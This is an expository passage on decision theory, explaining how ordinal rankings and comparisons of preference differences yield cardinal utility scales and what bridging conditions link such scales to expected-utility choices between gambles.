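# When Preferences with Ordinal and Cardinal Structure Imply Expected Utility

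## What it means for preferences to imply expected utility

Expected utility theory describes how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. A person who follows it gives each possible result a number, called its utility, that represents how good the result is. For each option, she multiplies the utility of each possible result by its probability and adds up the products. She then takes the option with the highest sum. Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, traces the rule to Daniel Bernoulli, who proposed in 1738 that people should judge a risky venture by its expected subjective value rather than its expected monetary return. An even chance of gaining $21,000 or losing $20,000 has an expected return of $500, but a person who turns it down need not be making a mistake, since the loss may take away more value than the gain would add.

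Bernoulli started from the rule, whereas theorists from the 1920s on asked what a person's preferences must be like for the rule to describe them. These preferences can include two kinds of comparison. An ordinal comparison is a judgement that one outcome is at least as good as another. A difference comparison, also called a judgement of strength of preference, is a judgement that exchanging b for a is at least as great an improvement as exchanging d for c. In *Foundations of Measurement* (1971), David Krantz, Duncan Luce, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky worked out when both kinds of judgement together determine a utility scale. Most of the difficulty lies in the separate question of whether such a scale also determines how to choose between gambles.

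The basic model has few parts, and Jansen (2025), in *Contributions to the Decision Theoretic Foundations of Machine Learning and Robust Statistics*, sets them out. An outcome is a result the person may end up with. A state is a way the world may turn out to be, over which she has no control. An act is an option that assigns an outcome to each state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) has a homely example, a walk on a day when it may rain. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.3:

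| | no rain (0.7) | rain (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| walk without umbrella | very comfortable | miserable and wet |
| walk with umbrella | comfortable | comfortable |

Write $f(s)$ for the outcome of act $f$ in state $s$, $P(s)$ for the probability of the state and $u$ for utility. The expected utility of the act is then

$$EU(f)=\sum_s P(s)\,u(f(s)).$$

If the walker assigns utility 0 to the miserable walk, 6 to the comfortable one and 10 to the very comfortable one, leaving the umbrella at home has expected utility 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Taking it has expected utility 6, so she leaves it. Once the outcomes have probabilities, each act amounts to a lottery, which in this literature means any set of outcomes with given probabilities.

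### Why a ranking is not enough

A second walker puts the comfortable walk at 8 and agrees with the first about everything else. Both rank the three outcomes in the same order, but 8 is more than 7, so the second walker takes the umbrella. If we know only the ranking, both sets of numbers describe it equally well, yet the formula leads to opposite choices.

A ranking is an ordinal scale. From the finishing places in a race, we can tell who beat whom but not by how much. With temperature, we can also compare differences. The rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is half the rise from 20 to 40, and the same holds in Fahrenheit, where the readings are 50, 68 and 104. But the claim that 20 degrees Celsius is "twice as hot" as 10 does not hold in Fahrenheit, because 68 is not twice 50. Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, call this kind of scale an interval scale, meaning that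 the unit and the zero are arbitrary but ratios of differences are not. They list cardinal utility as another example.

Changing the unit and the zero means replacing $u$ by $ku+m$, with $k$ positive. This positive affine transformation preserves expected utility comparisons, because the expectation of $ku+m$ is $k$ times the old expectation, plus $m$. If we multiply the first walker's numbers by 5 and subtract 20, the outcomes become −20, 10 and 30, the two acts have expected utilities of 15 and 10, and the walker still leaves the umbrella at home.

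Fishburn also proves the converse, that no other change of scale preserves the comparisons between all lotteries. For any outcome that lies between a better one and a worse one, some mixture of those two has the same expected utility. A new scale that orders all lotteries the same way must preserve this equality with the same mixing probability, so it must place the middle outcome at the same fraction of the distance between the other two. The same argument works for outcomes outside the interval, so the new values of the better and worse outcomes determine all the others.

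The words "every possible lottery" matter because a single choice can require less than a full cardinal scale. The first walker would have made the same choice about this walk if she had put the comfortable outcome anywhere below 7. She only needs to know whether "comfortable" lies more or less than seven tenths of the way up from "miserable and wet" to "very comfortable". Incomplete judgements may therefore still settle some of a person's choices.

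A ranking does determine how some differences compare. The improvement from miserable to very comfortable includes the improvement from miserable to comfortable, so it must be the greater of the two on any scale that respects the order. Gerasimou (2020), in *Efficient allocation with ordinal preference intensities*, credits Baccelli with the general point that every ordinal utility fixes some difference comparisons, which no permitted change of scale can reverse. But the walker has to weigh the step from miserable to comfortable against the separate step from comfortable to very comfortable, and the ranking doesn't determine which is greater.

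### What a representation theorem establishes

A representation theorem shows that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described by numbers in a stated way, and how unique those numbers are. Suppes and Zinnes treat existence and uniqueness as the two fundamental problems of measurement in general, including the measurement of weight. The simplest case is a ranking of a finite set of outcomes. If a person can compare every pair and never contradicts herself by ranking outcomes in a circle, there is a function $u$ such that $u(a) \geq u(b)$ exactly when $a$ is at least as good as $b$. The function is only weakly unique, because any other numbers in the same order represent the ranking equally well.

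It is easy to show only that some numerical representation exists. As the same two authors point out, any finite system of judgements matches some system of numbers if strange enough relations between the numbers are allowed. A theorem is interesting when the relation is a familiar one, such as "greater than" or "has the higher weighted average", and when the judgements leave little freedom in choosing the numbers.

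John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the standard theorem for lotteries in 1944. Its four axioms concern preferences between lotteries, not only between outcomes. Completeness means that, of any two lotteries, the person finds at least one to be at least as good as the other. Transitivity means that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. Continuity means that if B lies between A and C in preference, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence means that if B is at least as good as A, it remains so when each is mixed with C in the same proportions. Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function on outcomes whose expectation ranks the lotteries in the same order. That function is unique up to positive affine transformation. Parsert and Kaliszyk (2026) formalised the result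 for checking by computer in *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem*.

The axioms also provide a way to measure utility. We assign 1 to the very comfortable walk and 0 to the miserable one, then offer the walker a gamble between them. We vary the chance of the very comfortable walk until she finds the gamble exactly as good as a comfortable walk for certain. If that happens at 0.6, the comfortable walk has utility 0.6. Continuity guarantees that such a chance exists. Independence implies that replacing an outcome in a larger lottery with its matching gamble leaves the lottery exactly as good to her. Every lottery is therefore equivalent to a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, and its expected utility is the chance of the best outcome in that gamble.

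The theorem holds in both directions, so a single firm violation shows that no utility function fits. The best-known violation comes from the economist Maurice Allais. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, which uses lotteries with 100 numbered tickets, many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a lottery with 33 tickets for $2,500, 66 for $2,400 and one for nothing. Many of the same people prefer 33 tickets for $2,500 to 34 tickets for $2,400, where the remaining tickets pay nothing. Set $u(\$0)=0$. The first preference requires $0.34\,u(\$2400) > 0.33\,u(\$2500)$, and the second requires the reverse. No utilities for the three sums can satisfy both inequalities, however risk-averse the person is.

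Such a theorem does not show that the probabilities and utilities it assigns to a person describe that person's actual beliefs and desires. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that one can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, though it is not one. In their other example, Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves his preferences unchanged. The theorem still assigns him his old probabilities and utilities, though they no longer describe his mind. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, likewise objects that these theorems do not show that the probability function built from a person's preferences gives their actual degrees of belief.

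Meacham and Weisberg conclude that representation theorems can neither define belief and desire nor justify maximising expected utility. The Holmes case seems to show that a representation of someone's preferences differs from her state of mind, and anyone who infers the second from the first must add a psychological assumption. The mathematics does not need that assumption. In what follows, preferences "imply" expected utility if they order the options as the expectation of some utility function would, with that function unique up to the choice of unit and zero. The person need not calculate anything. The proof does not address whether she ought to hold preferences that satisfy the axioms.

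### Two routes to the rule

Theorists have reached the formula in two quite different ways, and they ask the person for different judgements.

On the difference route, she compares improvements between outcomes without considering gambles. Fishburn illustrates this with money, asking for the sum x at which the step from $0 to x is as great an improvement as the step from x to $100. If the answer is $40, then $40 lies halfway up the scale, and repeating the question between $0 and $40 and between $40 and $100 fills in the rest. Given suitable axioms on differences, these comparisons yield a cardinal utility, the value function $v$. Probabilities come from elsewhere, such as a weather record. What Fishburn calls the Bernoullian theory then adds the principle that she should maximise the expectation of $v$, which the difference comparisons do not imply.

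Von Neumann and Morgenstern use a formula of the same form and also take probabilities as given, but their halfway point is the sum a person would consider as good as an even chance of $0 or $100. Someone whose halfway point is $40 when she compares improvements may give $30 when asked about the gamble. In that case, her risky utility $u$, the function that describes her choices between lotteries, is not a positive affine transformation of $v$. The two functions rank outcomes the same way, but their expected values can rank lotteries differently. Getting from $v$ to $u$ requires a bridging condition, an assumption linking difference comparisons to choices between lotteries or acts.

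The act route derives both utility and probability from preferences between acts, without assuming any probabilities. Frank Ramsey sketched the idea in 1926, and Leonard Savage gave the classic version in 1954. If the walker would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if it stays dry, she evidently thinks rain is more likely. If she has enough preferences of this kind and they satisfy Savage's axioms, there is exactly one probability function, and a utility function unique up to positive affine transformation, such that expected utility ranks all her acts as she does. Luce and Krantz (1971), in *Conditional expected utility*, developed a variant in which acts are conditional on events.

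The act route establishes more than the difference route but also assumes more. Savage's walker must have preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states. With three outcomes and two states, there are nine such acts, including one that results in a miserable wet walk whether or not it rains, and she can perform only two of them. Savage also requires that the states divide so finely that changing an act's outcome on any one piece never overturns a strict preference, which is impossible with only "rain" and "no rain". Luce describes axiom systems for expected utility as combining principles of rationality with assumptions that ensure a rich stock of gambles. It matters which kind of axiom fails, because a violation of transitivity is, on most views, a fault in the preferences, whereas a richness assumption may fail only because the world doesn't contain the required acts.

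### The question and the order of the checks

Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Concepts for Decision Making under Severe Uncertainty*, reduce the classical theory to two requirements, a cardinal utility function and a single precise probability for each state. They think both are often too strict in practice, and most work on the subject has relaxed only the requirement about probability. The question is whether a person's preference judgements, together with what is known about the probabilities, determine a single cardinal utility function whose expectation must guide the choice. If they do not, the question is which choices they still determine.

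The parts of that question have a natural order, since a failure early on changes what there is to check later.

1. Do the ordinal and difference comparisons fit a single scale $v$, unique up to positive affine transformation? Complete comparisons that satisfy the axioms of Krantz and his co-authors do.
2. What connects that scale to gambles? It may be a bridging condition, or the person may have preferences between acts rich enough to yield utility and probability together.
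3. Does the connection hold for actual people, or do their strengths of preference and their risky choices come apart?
4. If an axiom fails, or some comparisons are missing, which utility functions still agree with every judgement on record?
5. Do those functions agree about the choice at hand?

A person can fail the first check but pass the last. A third walker, who is content to maximise expected utility, might only be able to place the comfortable walk between 7.5 and 9 on the scale from 0 to 10. She has no single cardinal utility, but at a 0.3 chance of rain she should still take the umbrella.

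## Building a cardinal scale from comparisons of differences

Suppose a woman might receive £0, £10, £25, £45 or £70. She judges that going from £0 to £10 would be exactly as great an improvement as going from £10 to £25, and that the steps from £25 to £45 and from £45 to £70 match them too. The steps grow in pounds because an extra pound is worth less to her when she already has more. If we give £0 the value 0 and £70 the value 1, four equal steps must cover the distance between them, which fixes her value function $v$:

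| sum | £0 | £10 | £25 | £45 | £70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |

Chapter 4 of *Foundations of Measurement* gives general conditions under which such comparisons produce a scale. Here $ab$ denotes the change from $b$ to $a$, and $ab \succsim cd$ denotes the judgement that $ab$ is at least as great an improvement as $cd$. The symbol $\sim$ means that two improvements are equal, and $\succ$ means that the first is strictly greater. A change for the worse counts as a negative improvement, and $aa$ is no change.

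### The axioms and the theorem

Krantz and his co-authors call a set of outcomes with such a relation an algebraic-difference structure if it satisfies five axioms.

1. Weak order: either $ab \succsim cd$ or $cd \succsim ab$, and if $ab \succsim cd$ and $cd \succsim ef$, then $ab \succsim ef$. The person can compare any two changes, and her comparisons are transitive.
2. Sign reversal: if $ab \succsim cd$, then $dc \succsim ba$. If one improvement is at least as great as another, undoing it is at least as great a loss.
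3. Concatenation: if $ab \succsim a'b'$ and $bc \succsim b'c'$, then $ac \succsim a'c'$. When each part of one change is at least as great as the matching part of another, so is the whole.
4. Solvability: if $ab \succsim cd \succsim aa$, there are outcomes $x$ and $y$ such that $ax \sim cd \sim yb$. From either end of a larger improvement, one can cut off a piece exactly equal to a smaller one.
5. Archimedean axiom: every strictly bounded standard sequence is finite. A standard sequence is a series of outcomes $a_1, a_2, a_3, \dots$ in which each step $a_{i+1}a_i$ equals $a_2a_1$, and the step is not zero. It is strictly bounded if some fixed difference exceeds the distance from $a_1$ to every member, in either direction. However small the step, then, only finitely many fit inside a given difference.

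The comparisons of differences already rank the outcomes, since $a$ is at least as good as $b$ when $ab \succsim bb$, so the axioms contain no separate ranking. Any ordinal comparisons the person has also given must agree with this ranking. *An Axiom for Concavifiable Preferences in View of Alt's Theory* (2021) calls this requirement consistency and gives it in a general form, where $x$ is at least as good as $y$ exactly when $xz \succsim yz$. Someone violates it if they prefer £25 to £10 but think £10 would be the greater improvement on £0.

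Theorem 2 of the chapter then establishes that there is a real-valued function $v$ on the outcomes such that

$$ab \succsim cd \quad\text{exactly when}\quad v(a)-v(b) \;\geq\; v(c)-v(d),$$

and that $v$ is unique up to positive affine transformation.

Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, distinguish a scale that is unique outright from one that is unique only for a given format of representation. The scale here is of the second kind, because it depends on the convention that equal differences in value represent equal improvements. If equal ratios represented them instead, the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 would record the woman's judgements about the five sums just as well. Once we choose differences, her judgements determine the scale except for its unit and zero.

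Concatenation is the axiom that lets us add improvements together. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, single it out for this reason, since measuring length works the same way, by placing rods end to end. To see what happens without it, suppose the woman still judges all four steps equal, but also judges that going from £25 to £70 is a greater improvement than going from £0 to £25. Perhaps she looks at the cash when the sums are further apart, and £45 is more than £25. Any scale would have to satisfy

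$$v(10)-v(0) \geq v(45)-v(25), \qquad v(25)-v(10) \geq v(70)-v(45).$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $v(25)-v(0) \geq v(70)-v(25)$, which contradicts her other judgement. So no values of $v$ fit all her judgements, even though she ranks the sums sensibly and no two of her judgements conflict.

### Why the scale exists and why it is unique

The proof resembles measuring a table with a short stick. Let £0 and £70 again have values 0 and 1, but suppose the woman can now compare every amount between them, down to any fraction of a penny. We want to find the value of £30.

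We choose a small improvement as the unit. Starting from £0, we find the sum one unit above it, then the sum one unit above that, and so on. By weak order, she can tell whether the distance left to £30 is at least one unit. As long as it is, solvability guarantees that the next sum exists. The sums form a standard sequence that never passes £30, so by the Archimedean axiom the process stops. Suppose five steps fit below £30 and ten below £70, with less than one step left over in each case. Then the value of £30, measured from £0, is between 5/11 and 6/10 of the value of £70.

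These counts measure distance only because of concatenation. If two sequences have the same number of steps, and each step in one equals the corresponding step in the other, then the total distances are equal. It therefore doesn't matter where on the scale we count the steps. Sign reversal extends the measure to losses, so a change that undoes five steps counts as minus five.

Next we refine the unit by splitting it at any sum strictly inside it and taking the smaller part as the new unit. Then we count again. If 56 steps now fit below £30 and 100 below £70, the value of £30 lies between 56/101 and 57/100 (roughly 0.554 and 0.570). Each new unit is at most half as great as the last, so the bounds converge to a single number, $v(30)$.

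The refining has to stop if it reaches an improvement that contains no smaller one. The counts are then exact, because any remainder would be a smaller improvement. This happens with the original five sums, where counting four steps was enough.

We still have to check that $v$ preserves strict comparisons. If $ab \succ cd$, solvability lets us cut a piece equal to $cd$ off $ab$ and leave a remainder. By the Archimedean axiom, finitely many copies of the remainder would together exceed the distance from £0 to £70, so the remainder has positive value and $v(a)-v(b) > v(c)-v(d)$.

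Pivato (2012), in *Multiutility representations for incomplete difference preorders*, describes preferences that fail at this point. A person cares about two goods, but infinitely more about one, so she would give up any amount of the lesser good for the slightest gain in the greater. Her comparisons of differences are complete and satisfy sign reversal and concatenation. If both goods can take any real value, they also satisfy solvability. But no number of equal steps in the lesser good adds up to even a small step in the greater, so no real-valued scale can represent her comparisons.

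The same counting shows that the scale is unique once two of its values are fixed. Suppose $v$ and $w$ both represent the woman's comparisons. We can change the unit and zero of $w$ so that, like $v$, it gives £0 the value 0 and £70 the value 1. Both functions must give equal steps equal values. If 100 whole steps fit below £70 and 56 fit below £30, each step is worth between 1/101 and 1/100 on either scale, and £30 is worth between 56/101 and 57/100. As the steps get smaller, the gap between these bounds shrinks to zero, so the two functions must agree.

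Suppes and Zinnes prove that adding axioms cannot improve on this. A positive affine transformation multiplies every difference by the same positive number, so it leaves every comparison of differences unchanged. Therefore, no further condition on those comparisons could determine a unit or a zero.

Gerasimou (2019), in *Simple Preference Intensity Comparisons*, objects to how precise the result is. On a cardinal scale, each improvement is an exact multiple of any other, as if people could perceive their preferences that precisely. On the five-sum scale, for example, going from £0 to £45 is exactly three times as great an improvement as going from £0 to £10. But the factor of three came from counting improvements the woman had judged equal, not from her judging one to be three times another. The objection has more force against the judgements of equality themselves, because a person may be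 unable to tell whether £25 or £26 makes two improvements equal, and the axioms allow no margin for that.

### Which axioms a scale requires

Four of the five axioms hold whenever a scale exists, so no value function can represent by differences the preferences of someone who violates any of them. Value differences are real numbers, so their order is complete and transitive. Negating both sides of an inequality reverses it, which gives sign reversal, and adding two inequalities gives concatenation. If each step has value $s$, at most $L/s$ steps fit into a distance $L$, which gives the Archimedean axiom.

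Solvability can fail even when a scale represents the comparisons. Suppose the only possible outcomes are £0, £10 and £45. The woman's scale still represents her comparisons, with values 0, 0.25 and 0.75. But to cut a piece equal to the step from £0 to £10 off the top of the step from £10 to £45, she would need £25, which is no longer available. Solvability therefore fails, though nothing is wrong with her preferences. Measurement theorists call such an axiom structural. *Continuity Postulates and Solvability Axioms in Economic Theory and in Mathematical Psychology* (2022) explains that a structural axiom admits fewer cases than the representation allows.

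Without solvability, the comparisons may not determine a unique scale, even once its zero and unit are chosen. With just those three sums, the woman's comparisons show only that the second step is greater than the first. If £0 has the value 0 and £45 the value 1, £10 could have any value between 0 and one half.

The axiom is hard to satisfy in small sets. Gerasimou points out that a finite set of outcomes meets it only if neighbouring outcomes are all equally far apart, and objects that this makes the model trivial and useless for finite problems such as assigning people to houses. People will hardly ever judge four houses to be equally spaced. However, Baccelli (2023), in *Ordinal Utility Differences*, overstates the requirement by writing that solvability forces the set to be uncountable, meaning too large to list even in an endless sequence. The whole numbers can be listed in such a sequence,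 and when compared by ordinary subtraction they satisfy even the stronger of the two versions Baccelli gives.

Suppes and Zinnes had already suggested using an equally spaced set as a standard for measuring other things, as a chemist weighs an unknown sample against a set of standard weights. If the woman finds a theatre ticket better than £25 and worse than £45, its value lies between 0.5 and 0.75, and a standard set with smaller steps would narrow the range. So the outcomes that interest her need not be equally spaced, as long as she can compare them with a set that is. For the houses, the standard would probably have to be money, which many allocation problems exclude.

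Without solvability, the necessary axioms are too weak to guarantee a numerical representation for finite sets. Suppes and Zinnes report a proof by Dana Scott and Suppes that no simple finite list of axioms picks out all the finite sets of difference comparisons that have such a representation.

The person must also compare *every* pair of changes, and Baccelli argues that this is the requirement that separates a cardinal scale from a ranking. Baccelli shows that the difference comparisons settled by a ranking alone satisfy sign reversal, concatenation and the Archimedean axiom without further assumptions, but are not complete. If we place four different outcomes in every possible order, the ranking leaves the comparison between $ab$ and $cd$ open in a third of the cases. In all of these, the two changes lie side by side or partly overlap.

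Paul Samuelson wrote in 1938 that there was no reason why a person's preferences should obey concatenation, which he called an "arbitrary restriction". Baccelli replies that it can't be entirely arbitrary, since every ranking obeys it in the comparisons of differences that the ranking settles. That is correct, but it answers only part of the complaint. The woman who judged the step from £25 to £70 too great broke the axiom using only comparisons that her ranking leaves open, so having a ranking doesn't guarantee that a person will obey concatenation.

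### Positive-difference structures

Definition 1 of the chapter (p. 147) concerns the positive-difference structure, a related but different object. Later authors sometimes cite that page for difference measurement in general. Baccelli and Mongin, for example, cite it when they mention axioms for signed differences.

In a positive-difference structure, the person compares only certain pairs of outcomes $ab$, which we can take to be those where $a$ is better than $b$. Weak order, concatenation, solvability and the Archimedean axiom apply to these pairs much as before. Sign reversal no longer applies, because reversing an improvement gives a pair outside this set. Two requirements replace it. If $ab$ and $bc$ are improvements, then $ac$ must also be an improvement, and it must be strictly greater than either of them.

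The resulting theorem attaches numbers to improvements instead of outcomes. There is a positive function $\varphi$ that preserves the order of the improvements and satisfies

$$\varphi(ac)=\varphi(ab)+\varphi(bc).$$

The measure $\varphi$ is unique up to the choice of unit. Its zero is not arbitrary, because improvements, like lengths, have a natural zero, which here is no change at all. To assign values to the outcomes themselves, we assume that of any two different outcomes one is better. We choose one outcome $o$ and give it the value 0. Each better outcome $a$ receives $\varphi(ao)$, and each worse one receives $-\varphi(oa)$. Because $\varphi$ is additive, the difference between any two of these values is the size of the improvement between the outcomes, so we again have a $v$ that is unique except for its unit and zero.

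With this version, someone collecting judgements no longer needs any comparisons between two losses, or between a loss and a gain.

### From Alt to Köbberling

Baccelli and Mongin trace the idea to a 1909 passage in which Vilfredo Pareto considered whether a consumer can tell which of two changes would satisfy him more. Pareto dismissed such comparisons as too imprecise for science. In 1934 Oskar Lange claimed that they would yield a cardinal utility function, but his proof was unsound. The mathematician Franz Alt corrected this in 1936 by stating axioms on comparisons between pairs of outcomes and proving one of the first representation theorems for utility. Ragnar Frisch had written down a similar relation in 1926, but without proper axioms.

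Suppes and Winet (1955), in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, cited Frisch and Lange but did not know of Alt's work. Their eleven axioms concern unsigned differences, so their function represents comparisons of $|v(a)-v(b)|$ with $|v(c)-v(d)|$, and they use a separate relation to show which outcome is better. Baccelli and Mongin find the use of unsigned differences slightly embarrassing, since the same article contains the clearest statement of the programme for signed differences.

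Suppes and Winet also assume that there is a midpoint between any two outcomes. This makes it easy to refine the unit, because one can halve an interval as often as one likes. They defend the assumption by citing psychological experiments in which people pick the tone halfway between two others. But a scale does not require midpoints. None of the five sums lies halfway between £0 and £10, yet the five still have a scale. Krantz and his co-authors instead assume solvability, which the five sums satisfy.

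Köbberling (2006), in *Strength of preference and cardinal utility*, gives simpler and more general conditions and derives the earlier results on cardinal utility as corollaries. In Baccelli's restatement, the theorem assumes a form of solvability in which, for any starting outcome $e$ and difference $ab$, if one outcome lies further than $ab$ from $e$ and another lies less far, then some outcome lies exactly that far. Under this assumption, a difference representation exists if and only if the relation is a weak order that satisfies concatenation, the Archimedean axiom, neutrality and separability. Neutrality requires that staying at one outcome be equal to staying at any other, $aa \sim bb$. Separability requires that if $ab \succsim cb$, then $ad \succsim cd$, so the ranking of two changes that begin from the same outcome doesn't depend on which outcome that is.

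The 1971 axioms already imply both new conditions. By weak order, $aa \succsim bb$ or $bb \succsim aa$, and sign reversal derives each from the other, so neutrality holds. Separability follows from concatenation if we add the same change $bd$ to both sides. Köbberling's advance is to assume less. As Baccelli notes, Köbberling's own version is stronger than the restatement because it needs some of the axioms only for equal differences. The theorem also separates the richness assumption from the conditions on the person's comparisons. If the set of outcomes is rich enough, those conditions are necessary and sufficient for a scale.

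Solvability also lets one theorem cover settings that look quite different. Several earlier authors instead assumed continuity, with outcomes that vary without gaps, such as amounts of money. If a person's comparisons change continuously with the amount, then some sum between "too little" and "too much" must match exactly. Continuity on such a set therefore guarantees the matching outcomes that solvability requires.

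### Can choices reveal differences?

Many economists rejected the approach because they doubted its data. R. G. D. Allen wrote in 1935 that the assumption about differences could not be put in terms of a person's acts of choice, and that it "can only be supported by introspection" or by asking others about theirs. A choice between tea and coffee shows which one someone prefers, but it doesn't seem to show whether she prefers tea to coffee more than she prefers cake to bread.

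Suppes and Winet saw little wrong with relying on introspection, particularly in welfare economics, but they also proposed ways to observe how people compare differences. In one, an experimenter gives a housewife a toaster and a waxer, then lets her exchange either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. If she exchanges the toaster, the improvement from toaster to waffle iron is presumably at least as great for her as the improvement from waxer to blender. They also proposed asking how much she would pay for each exchange. This assumes only that she would pay more for a greater improvement, not that money has constant value.

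Both proposals need further assumptions. When the housewife exchanges her toaster, she in effect chooses a waffle iron and a waxer over a toaster and a blender. Suppes and Winet recognise that this choice reveals differences in value only if the value of each appliance doesn't depend on which other one she owns. Baccelli and Mongin add that if both exchanges would leave her worse off, she would simply keep what she has. The experimenter would have to force her to make an exchange to learn which loss is greater, and they think a forced choice is less reliable evidence than a free one. This problem does not arise for positive differences, where both exchanges are improvements.

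Choice frequencies are another possible source of comparisons of differences. Suppes and Zinnes suggest that if someone picks $a$ over $b$ more often than $c$ over $d$, we may take the first difference to be greater. This can work for tones or colours that people confuse. It fails for the five sums, because anyone who likes money will always choose £70 over £0 and £10 over £0, so the two frequencies will be the same.

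*Derived Strengths of Preference Relations on Coordinates* (Wakker, 1988) answers Allen's objection more directly, by deriving strengths of preference from ordinary preferences between options with several components. Suppose each option is a sum of money and the time spent queuing for it. The woman is indifferent between £0 after one hour and £10 after two, so the step from £0 to £10 makes up for an extra hour in the queue. She is also indifferent between £10 after one hour and £25 after two. The step from £10 to £25 makes up for the same extra hour, so the two steps are equal. If the steps from £25 to £45 and from £45 to £70 also make up for that hour, her choices give the whole standard sequence without her being asked to compare improvements.

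In general, let $A$ and $B$ be two queuing times. The choices reveal that $xy$ is at least as great as $rs$ if she finds

$$(x,A) \succsim (y,B) \quad\text{and}\quad (s,B) \succsim (r,A),$$

where $\succsim$ now stands for ordinary preference between options. The exchange of $y$ for $x$ is enough to make up for having $A$ instead of $B$, while the exchange of $s$ for $r$ is at most just enough.

Different queuing times might give conflicting answers. The steps from £0 to £10 and from £10 to £25 both made up for the second hour, but only the step from £10 to £25 might make up for waiting five hours instead of three. Wakker considers the case where money and time both matter, both vary continuously, and her preferences between options are a continuous weak order. He shows that triple cancellation, a condition that rules out such conflicts, then holds if and only if she values each option by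 a sum $V_1(\text{money})+V_2(\text{time})$ with $V_1$ and $V_2$ continuous. The representation is cardinal. With three or more components that matter, a simpler condition is enough: a component on which two options agree never affects which of them she prefers.

The method is still in use. *Implicit Smooth Ambiguity* (2026), which studies choice when probabilities are unclear, also first derives a relation from changes that compensate for one another, then applies the algebraic-difference theorem of Krantz and his co-authors to obtain its scales.

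Wakker's construction shows that choices can reveal differences of some kind, but not that they reveal the differences Lange and Allen were discussing. $V_1$ measures what money will compensate for. The woman might feel that the steps from £0 to £10 and from £10 to £25 are equal improvements and still be willing to queue longer for one than for the other. Her judgements and her tradeoffs could each satisfy every axiom and yet yield different scales, so we need evidence that they agree before treating the two scales as one.

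## Getting from a cardinal scale to choices between gambles

The theorem on differences does not cover gambles, so a person can satisfy every axiom and still choose between gambles in many different ways. Suppose Anna, Beth and Carla share the money scale built above, on which £0, £10, £25, £45 and £70 have values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. They can also compare all the sums in between, and they agree on every comparison of differences. We offer each of them a coin toss that pays £70 on heads and nothing on tails, and ask what sum for certain would be just as good.

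Anna maximises the expectation of $v$. For her the gamble has value 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, so it is worth £25. Beth maximises the expectation of $\sqrt{v}$, which is also 0.5. The gamble is worth £10 to her, because $\sqrt{v}$ is 0.5 at £10. Carla gives the better outcome of an even gamble a weight of 0.4 and the worse outcome 0.6. For her the gamble has value 0.4, so it is worth between £10 and £25.

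Beth satisfies all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but her risky utility is $\sqrt{v}$, not $v$. Carla follows a different rule, rank-dependent utility, which Wakker (1994), in *Separating Marginal Utility and Probabilistic Risk Aversion*, traces to John Quiggin. List the outcomes of a lottery from best to worst as $x_1,\dots,x_n$, with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$. The value of the lottery is

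$$\sum_i \pi_i\,v(x_i), \qquad \pi_i=\varphi(p_1+\dots+p_i)-\varphi(p_1+\dots+p_{i-1}),$$

where $\varphi$ rises from $\varphi(0)=0$ to $\varphi(1)=1$. The function transforms the chance of getting $x_i$ or better, and the weight of $x_i$ is what it adds to that transformed chance. For Carla, $\varphi(0.5)=0.4$.

Earlier theories transformed each probability separately, which can give a gamble a lower value than its worst outcome. If each outcome of an even gamble between £45 and £70 had weight 0.4, the gamble would have value 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7, which is less than the 0.75 of £45 for certain. Carla's rule gives 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.85.

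Carla does not maximise expected utility for any utility function. Suppose she did for some $u$, with $u=0$ at £0 and $u=1$ at £70. She finds an even gamble between these sums as good as the sum with $v=0.4$, so $u$ must be 1/2 there. An even gamble between that sum and £70 has value 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64, so $u$ must be 3/4 at $v=0.64$. Similarly, $u$ must be 1/4 at $v=0.16$. An even gamble between the sums with $v=0.64$ and $v=0.16$ then has an expected utility of 1/2, so its value should be 0.4. But Carla's rule gives 0.4 × 0.64 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.352.

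### A condition on even gambles

The most direct bridging condition links each comparison of differences to a pair of even gambles. Write $\langle x,y\rangle$ for a lottery that gives $x$ or $y$ with equal chances. The condition is that

$$ab \succsim cd \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \langle a,d\rangle \text{ is at least as good as } \langle b,c\rangle.$$

Pivato gives an example where this looks natural. Suppose a coin toss will give you $b$ on heads and $d$ on tails, and you can either raise $b$ to $a$, which gives $\langle a,d\rangle$, or raise $d$ to $c$, which gives $\langle b,c\rangle$. Since heads and tails are equally likely, it seems sensible to make the greater improvement.

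If the person also satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the gap closes quickly. She then has a risky utility $u$, and $\langle a,d\rangle$ is at least as good as $\langle b,c\rangle$ exactly when

$$\tfrac12u(a)+\tfrac12u(d)\geq\tfrac12u(b)+\tfrac12u(c), \quad\text{that is,}\quad u(a)-u(b)\geq u(c)-u(d).$$

This holds exactly when $ab \succsim cd$, by the bridging condition. So $u$ and $v$ both represent her comparisons of differences. A scale that represents these comparisons is unique except for its unit and zero, so maximising the expectation of $u$ is the same as maximising the expectation of $v$.

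Beth violates the condition. She judges the steps from £0 to £10 and from £10 to £25 equal, so she ought to find £10 for certain exactly as good as an even gamble between £0 and £25. But her utility for £10 is 0.5, and her expected utility for the gamble is about 0.35.

The argument needs a set of outcomes rich enough to make $v$ unique, unlike the set of just £0, £10 and £45.

We can also reach the result without the full independence axiom if we assume substitution of equivalents and continuity. Substitution of equivalents means that if we replace part of a lottery with something equally good, the lottery is as good as before. Continuity here means that small changes in a probability make only small changes in what a gamble is worth.

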